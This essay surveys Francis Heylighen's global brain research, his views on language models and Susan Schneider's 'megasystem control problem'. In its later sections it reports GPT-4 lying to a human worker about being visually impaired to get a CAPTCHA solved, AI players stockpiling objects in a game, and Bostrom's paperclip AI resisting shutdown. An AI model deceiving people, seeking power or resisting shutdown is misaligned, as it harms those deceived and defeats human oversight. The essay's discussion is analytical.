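An agent deals with as much of the challenge as it can and passes the rest along its links to other agents. A link grows stronger when agents benefit from a challenge that reaches them through it, while useless links weaken and eventually disappear.

In an invented example, a clinic has 20 doses of vaccine and needs 100, and it has no refrigerator and needs one. Its situation is (20, 0) and its need is (100, 1), so the challenge is (−80, −1). It turns to a supplier, which sends 80 doses but has no refrigerators. The supplier passes the remaining challenge, (0, −1), to a shop it knows. Next time, the clinic is more likely to ask the same supplier, and the supplier to ask the same shop. After many such exchanges, problems should take fewer steps to reach people who can solve them.

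Evo Busseniers programmed a first version of the model and presented it in May 2013. *Simulating the Global Brain with MATLAB* (Busseniers, 2013) lists the settings that could vary, including how fast links learn and what share of the challenges agents pass on. The main measure was the increase in the network's distributed intelligence. Busseniers also examined the shape of the network and which agents became connected. The summary of the talk mentions results but gives no figures.

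Even good figures would need careful reading, because the rule strengthens whatever links have brought benefits, so some improvement is nearly built into the model. It would be more informative to know how large the improvement is, whether it persists when agents cheat or compete, and whether anything similar happens in data from a real network. Later in 2013, Veitas was building a more flexible, open-source program for such studies. In 2015, in the abstract of a talk called *The Global Brain*, Heylighen still described the large-scale simulation as something the institute was developing.

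### Matching offers and needs

The most concrete use Heylighen proposed for the model is the offer network, an idea he took from Goertzel. In this moneyless economy, software matches what people offer with what they need. Ordinary barter requires two people who each have what the other wants. Heylighen's *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand* explains how to avoid this requirement by writing each person's terms as a rule. "A → B" means that someone will provide B if they receive A.

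For example, Ann will give Dutch lessons if someone repairs her bicycle (repair → lessons). Bert will repair bicycles if someone looks after his children (childcare → repair), and Carla will look after children if someone gives her Dutch lessons (lessons → childcare). No two of them can make a deal, but the three rules form a closed loop, so everyone can get what they want. A program can find such loops by starting from Ann's need, finding a rule that meets it, then finding another that meets that rule's condition, and so on until the chain returns to Ann. With millions of participants, it could find loops too long for anyone to notice.

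Heylighen wants to do without money because prices reflect only the needs of people who can pay. Someone who falls ill and loses a job needs more help than before but has less to spend, so the market responds less. Money can also be accumulated without limit, which makes the rich richer.

Heylighen concedes that an offer network is "little more than a promising idea". Without money to make up the difference, offers and needs would have to match exactly, and people would have to describe them precisely enough for a computer. He takes his remedy from small communities that rely on gifts, where everyone knows who gives and who only takes. A global network would need a large supply of unconditional gifts to fill gaps in the loops, and a reputation system to track each person's contributions. But if people with a high reputation get what they ask for more easily, reputation begins to work rather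 like money. Whoever calculates it would also have considerable power.

Heylighen's later article *The offer network protocol* (2016) sketches the mathematics and a plan for building the system step by step, using existing technologies such as recommendation systems and the Internet of Things. The aim is to find self-sustaining subnetworks, whose members together produce everything they consume. He expects the finished platform to tackle "nearly all practical and theoretical problems". The article is a proposal, and a small working network in one town would have been better evidence for that claim than the mathematics.

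### Recognition and publications

In 2015 the Web Intelligence Consortium, an association of researchers, gave Heylighen its Outstanding Technology Contribution Award, which CLEA says was for his work on the global brain. The same year CLEA organized a conference in Vienna on the global brain and the future information society. In his abstract for it, Heylighen predicted that within a few decades the global brain would have "a pragmatic version" of omniscience, omnipresence, omnipotence and omnibenevolence. He acknowledged many dangers along the way but called his scenario fundamentally optimistic, a counterweight to predictions of doom.

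A special issue of the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* followed in January 2017. Heylighen and his Brussels colleague Marta Lenartowicz introduced it in *The Global Brain as a Model of the Future Information Society* (Heylighen and Lenartowicz, 2017), and the contributors discussed political, economic and philosophical aspects of the global brain. Another Brussels colleague, Cadell Last, wrote on the global brain and the future of human society in 2014 and published a book on the subject, *Global Brain Singularity*, in 2020.

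### Control and individuality

Since antiquity, people have compared society to a body to justify obedience. Heylighen recalls the Roman consul Menenius Agrippa, who told the rebellious plebeians that the hands should not rise against the other organs. Marxists dislike the comparison because it makes the existing order look natural, and free-market advocates dislike it because it reduces individuals to cells in a collective, as they believe Hitler, Stalin and Mao did.

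Heylighen answers that a more "organic" society would have more freedom and diversity. *The Global Superorganism* (2007), to which he refers for the argument, models society's control system on the market, where buyers and sellers adjust to each other through prices and goods reach the people who want them without a planner. A global brain would likewise have no centre from which a dictator could rule.

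This is a reasonable answer to the fear of central control for the network Heylighen has in mind, but the existing network has owners. In his paper on offer networks, he complains that companies such as Facebook, Uber and Airbnb lock in their users and take a share of the profit from better coordination. He expected a universal protocol to absorb these platforms, as the Internet had absorbed the separate computer networks of the 1980s, but they still exist.

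Heylighen has more trouble with individuality. To explain how a global society could stop people from taking without contributing, he relies on the pressure to conform that he had described with Campbell. Someone who breaks the rules is usually "a minority of one", so the pressure on that person is very strong. But a dissenter or an inventor is usually in the same position, and the majority in his account imposes its beliefs and ideas as well as its rules of conduct. He does not explain how a society could deter free riders this way without also deterring dissenters and inventors.

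In 1996, Heylighen and Bollen asked whether people would agree to such close ties with a system they only partly control. They thought that most would, because nobody would want to miss the benefits, and that each user might have to contribute some knowledge in return. People could refuse in principle, but refusing would put them at a disadvantage once everyone else depended on the system, as living without a smartphone does now.

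### Whether the institute is still active

Heylighen wrote on his June 2018 home page that he directed ECCO and the GBI and would soon also direct CLEA. PESA Agora's June 2019 editorial, *Wiring the global brain*, also describes the institute as active. His current CLEA profile lists him as research director of CLEA and ECCO and does not mention the GBI. The World Economic Forum's undated profile, *Vrije Universiteit Brussel*, still lists the institute as part of the university but may be old.

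The best evidence of the institute's status is CLEA's *Themes and research groups*, which mentions a project that left the centre in November 2026 and so has been updated since then. It still lists the global brain among CLEA's research themes, but says only that the donation had made it possible to create an institute. Heylighen and his colleagues do not seem to have announced that the GBI closed. It most likely stopped operating as a separate institute some time after 2019, perhaps because the donation ran out, and its research continued under CLEA and ECCO.

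## Present position and public views on artificial intelligence

As of late 2026, Heylighen is a professor at the VUB and the research director of CLEA. He headed the centre until 2024, when it merged with the university's Centre for Logic and Philosophy of Science (CLPS). The merged group kept the name CLEA, and Karen François, a philosopher of science who had run CLPS with three co-directors, became its general director. CLEA's *Latest events* page, which includes seminars up to 23 October 2026, still lists both of them in these posts. François's staff profile, *Karen François*, lists Heylighen as the merged group's "research contact", which sounds like a smaller role.

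He teaches mostly philosophy students. His courses are Complexity and Evolution; Mind, Brain & Body; Technology & Society; and Effective Thinking. On his CLEA profile he reports some 200 publications, more than 14,000 citations and an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 of his publications have at least 59 citations each. The profile is undated, but it gives his new title, so he must have updated it in 2024 or later. A copy of his home page from July 2019 lists nearly 9,000 citations and an h-index of 50, so more than a third of his citations have been added since then. The figures come from Google Scholar, which counts more kinds of documents than most citation databases.

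### Human Energy and the noosphere

In recent years Heylighen has often used Teilhard's term "noosphere" for the global brain. This is probably related to new support from Human Energy, a non-profit organization that the Kacyra Family Foundation founded in 2018. In a press release, Human Energy (2023) describes its aim as spreading awareness of the noosphere as a source of meaning. Its president, Ben Kacyra, said that as a student he had found meaning in neither religion nor science, and that Teilhard's work had changed this.

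CLEA helped to organize a conference at Berkeley on 17–19 November 2023, which Human Energy had initiated for the centenary of the noosphere concept. Goertzel and Bollen spoke, and Heylighen gave a talk and joined a panel on how AI could help to develop a healthy noosphere. CLEA reports that one of the panel's conclusions was that this is feasible but needs a great deal of cooperation. A second conference, on the noosphere and the Global South, took place at Mohammed VI Polytechnic University in Morocco on 16–18 December 2024. The VUB research portal lists Heylighen as a chair of both conferences.

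The Moroccan programme, from the university's Institute for Advanced Studies (UM6P-IAS), lists him on Human Energy's advisory board and science steering committee. It also includes a tribute to the late Kacyra for founding and financing the organization. The programme still lists Heylighen as director of CLEA, although François had taken over that year.

Human Energy also funded a working paper by Heylighen and two colleagues and co-sponsored a one-day workshop, the Noosphere Lab, at the VUB on 26 June 2026. He therefore advises an organization that pays for some of his research. Such arrangements are common, but Human Energy exists to promote the outlook that the paper defends.

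The Noosphere Lab applied Heylighen's ideas on a small scale. In the morning he spoke about stigmergy, the technical term for the way ants and Wikipedia's contributors coordinate their work. In the afternoon about 30 people were to write a story together in a shared online document, and then an encyclopedia entry on "The power of collective thinking in the noosphere". This was more of a demonstration than the experiment CLEA called it, since the plan did not include a comparison with people writing alone and the subject of the entry tended to encourage a favourable answer.

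### The Third Story

*The Third Story of the Universe*, a working paper by Heylighen, Beigi and Vidal (2024), starts from a psychological problem. (The VUB dates the paper to 2024, but the current text is from 14 April 2025.) People cope better with stress if they find life comprehensible, manageable and meaningful. The sociologist Aaron Antonovsky called this a "sense of coherence". Heylighen and his colleagues think that a constant stream of alarming, disconnected information has worn this sense down, and that people need a better account of the world and their place in it.

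They call religious accounts such as Genesis the First Story. These accounts tell people why they exist and what they should do, but science has made most of their factual claims hard to believe.

The Second Story is the clockwork universe of Newtonian physics. It has given people accurate predictions and powerful technology, but no values. Heylighen and his colleagues sum up its assumptions as the conservation of distinctions, an idea from his doctoral thesis. This conservation leaves no room for anything new. The Second Story's success is also hard to explain on its own terms. People use science to improve their lives, which means choosing between options and judging some to be better, but in a clockwork universe there is no choice and nothing is better than anything else.

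In the Third Story, the universe organizes itself step by step into particles, atoms, cells, minds and societies. Parts that fit together last longer than those that do not. A neutron on its own soon decays, for example, but inside an atomic nucleus it can last indefinitely. Coral polyps shelter algae, and the algae feed the polyps. Heylighen and colleagues call such mutual benefit "synergy" and argue that natural selection tends to favour it over conflict. They conclude that people should avoid conflict and waste, develop their abilities and look for arrangements from which everyone gains.

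The paper's history of the universe is mostly standard science, but the preference for synergy is more doubtful. Heylighen and colleagues write that parasites tend to become helpful partners of their hosts in the long run. Some do, but malaria parasites have been killing people for thousands of years. Selection favours the strains that spread best, and these can be harmful.

Deriving values from facts is no easier than it was in the Principia Cybernetica Project. Heylighen and colleagues criticize the Second Story on the grounds that a map does not determine where to travel. The same objection applies to their own account, because knowing what tends to survive does not determine what people should value.

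They also present the Covid pandemic as evidence that the noosphere is resilient and intelligent. The virus killed millions, but they note that it caused no famine, economic collapse or lasting recession, and that researchers working together over the Internet developed vaccines in record time. The vaccines are a good example of what a global network of people can do. Resilience is harder to judge from one case, because a deadlier virus might have kept far more truck drivers and nurses from working.

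As for the psychological benefit, the paper cites a study in which people with a strong sense of coherence had less anxiety and depression, while religiosity on its own made no difference. This is a reason to want a sense of coherence, but it doesn't show that a story about evolution would provide one. Giving people Antonovsky's questionnaire before and after they learn the story would be a fairly easy way to find out. Human Energy's three-month online class in 2023, which had 150 participants, would have been a suitable place to do this.

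### The singularity papers

The singularity is a hypothetical runaway growth in intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that a machine slightly better than people at designing machines could design a better one, which could design a better one still, until the machines were far beyond human understanding. Heylighen replied in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012). The title refers to the philosophers' thought experiment of a brain kept alive in a jar. His argument goes roughly as follows:

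1. Intelligence depends on a rich, continuous exchange with the outside world, through the senses and through action.
2. A closed program that only improves itself has no such exchange.
3. So a superhuman intelligence can't arise inside a closed program.
4. People, computers and other technologies together do have this exchange, and they are organizing themselves into a network.
5. So a superhuman intelligence can emerge only as that network, the global brain.

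The first three steps are plausible for many subjects. A program that thought about medicine for a million years without seeing a patient or running a trial could not find out which of its theories were true. The steps are less convincing for mathematics and programming, where a program can check much of its own work.

The larger difficulty is in the fifth step, because an AI system does not have to be closed. Developers now connect AI systems to the web and other software and let them act. In one test, GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, by claiming to be visually impaired. By late 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks) could work through long programming jobs with little supervision, running the code, reading the error messages and trying again. These are exchanges with the outside world, though not bodily ones like an animal's.

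Language models also cast some doubt on the first step, because they acquired a wide range of abilities mainly from text, without first learning to see or move. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, notes that developers achieved language understanding and step-by-step reasoning, which many people had thought were decades away, largely by making the models bigger.

Heylighen could answer that people with bodies wrote the text, and that an AI system which uses the web, hires workers and takes instructions is part of the network and not a brain in a vat. This is reasonable, but it makes his conclusion much less reassuring. If one company's system did nearly all the thinking, and people only asked the questions and kept the electricity on, it would still belong to a network of people and machines, but it would be very close to what Chalmers had in mind. So how much of the thinking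 and deciding people still do matters more than whether an AI is connected to them.

Heylighen described the outcome he expects in "Return to Eden?", published in 2014 in a book Goertzel co-edited. In the abstract (Heylighen 2013, *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*), he explains what he means by giving the global brain "divine" attributes. Omniscience, for instance, is knowing everything needed to solve people's problems, and omnipotence is being able to provide any product or service at negligible cost. He compared the result to a return to the Garden of Eden.

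He also listed what he considered the most important dangers on the way there. Failures could cascade through a tightly connected world, "psychological parasites" could spread and make people lose touch with reality, a passive lifestyle could erode people's abilities, and rapid change could provoke a conservative backlash. The second and third fit current worries about social media and chatbots quite well. The list does not include an AI system escaping human control. His 2015 abstract mentions superintelligent robots only as an example of the doom-laden predictions he wants to counter.

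### The 2026 essays on language models

Heylighen also writes for a wider public in a Substack newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*. In March 2026 he published "Why LLMs are Not Sentient", subtitled "and Why That Matters for Existential Risk", and two days later "Can Chatbots suffer?", subtitled "More on (lack of) goal-directedness in AI". Other essays that spring were about AI and the future of humanity, and about people's role in "growing" information instead of consuming it. These essays reached a fairly small audience. By May the one on sentience had 16 likes, compared with 452 for a February essay on stigmergy.

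The titles make it clear that he does not think language models are sentient, and that he connects this with a lack of goals. His academic work probably explains why. In the Third Story paper, he and his colleagues trace goals back to the first living cells. A bacterium swims towards food and away from poison, which requires at least a minimal awareness of its own state and its surroundings. They therefore trace sensation and a rudimentary mind back to the first cells too. A language model does not have to find food or avoid poison to continue existing, so on this account it would have no goals of its own and nothing to feel.

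The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger makes a similar case in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). He argues that living systems manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, while algorithms get theirs from someone else. He concludes that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't become so.

This position is slightly awkward for a cybernetician. In cybernetics, a thermostat counts as pursuing a goal even though a person chose the temperature. By that standard, an AI agent that keeps rewriting a program until it passes every test is clearly goal-directed. It makes more sense to say that such systems lack goals *of their own*, and the evidence from long tasks is compatible with this. An agent that works for hours on a program can hold on to a goal and break it into smaller ones, but that doesn't show it would have wanted to write the program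 if nobody had asked.

But the smaller goals can cause trouble. In the CAPTCHA case, GPT-4 came up with the lie while carrying out a task the testers had given it. OpenAI researchers also had two teams of AI players compete in a simulated game of hide-and-seek, and the players began stockpiling objects on their own to gain an advantage.

This limits what anyone can conclude about existential risk from an AI's lack of sentience. A model with no feelings and no goals of its own is unlikely to rebel out of resentment or ambition. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example of a dangerous AI has neither. Its owners tell it to make paperclips, and it turns everything on Earth, including people, into material for them. It resists being switched off only because that would stop it making paperclips. If Heylighen's point is that AI without sentience poses less existential risk, as the subtitle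 suggests, his argument addresses the fear of rebellion but not the harm a machine could do by following a badly chosen instruction.

### Susan Schneider's global brain

Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, also thinks that people and machines are forming a global brain, but is much more worried about it. She argues that today's language models already far exceed people in some respects, even if they are worse in others. Companies such as Google are linking these systems to their search engines, e-mail, maps and phones, which could turn them into one or more global brains. People become part of such a system when they supply it with information and respond to what it sends back, as users of social media already do.

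Schneider distinguishes a global brain that an organization controls from one that has begun to set its own goals and act on them. She considers both dangerous, because a government could use the first for surveillance and the second might escape everyone's control.

Schneider calls the second danger the "megasystem control problem". Each company tests and corrects its own products. In 2023, for example, Microsoft limited the release of its Bing chatbot and changed it after it behaved erratically. But many companies' systems now interact online, and some compete with each other. Their combined behaviour could be harmful even if each system had passed its own tests, and no company or government has authority over all of them. Schneider compares product-by-product testing to studying a single bird to understand a flock. It may even be hard to tell where a megasystem begins and ends, since several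 networks can use the same app for different purposes.

Heylighen sees the system's lack of a centre as protection against dictatorship, while Schneider sees it as a reason why nobody may be able to correct the system. Both compare society to a body made of cells, but Schneider puts more emphasis on the freedom that cells lose by joining it.

Schneider cites a 1997 paper by Heylighen and counts him among the older writers on the global brain. She calls their view utopian and says that they did not anticipate problems with AI alignment, cybersecurity or social media bubbles. This is only partly fair to him. He wrote about cascading failures and about ideas that make people lose touch with reality, and he proposed a "global immune system" as a precaution. But she is right about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, at least in that his list of main dangers omits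 it. An immune system would also need some way to decide which programs and ideas count as infections, and whoever decided would have much of the central power that Heylighen expects the network not to need.

Her own case also has gaps. She claims only that a global brain will probably exist within five to ten years, if it does not already. She is uncertain partly because governments may be running secret systems, which is hard to confirm or rule out. The hide-and-seek experiment, which she uses as evidence that interacting AI systems seek power, took place in a simple simulated world whose rules rewarded winning.

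A more realistic case came in early 2026 with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Schneider told Nautilus that she and the researcher Kyle Kilian had warned of something similar a few years earlier, in which agents from different companies interacted freely on the Internet. Moltbook showed that people will readily set up such a system. It was weaker evidence that the agents would develop aims of their own because, as Nautilus noted, it was difficult to tell which posts were real. The best-documented harm was a data leak that exposed users' e-mails and private messages.
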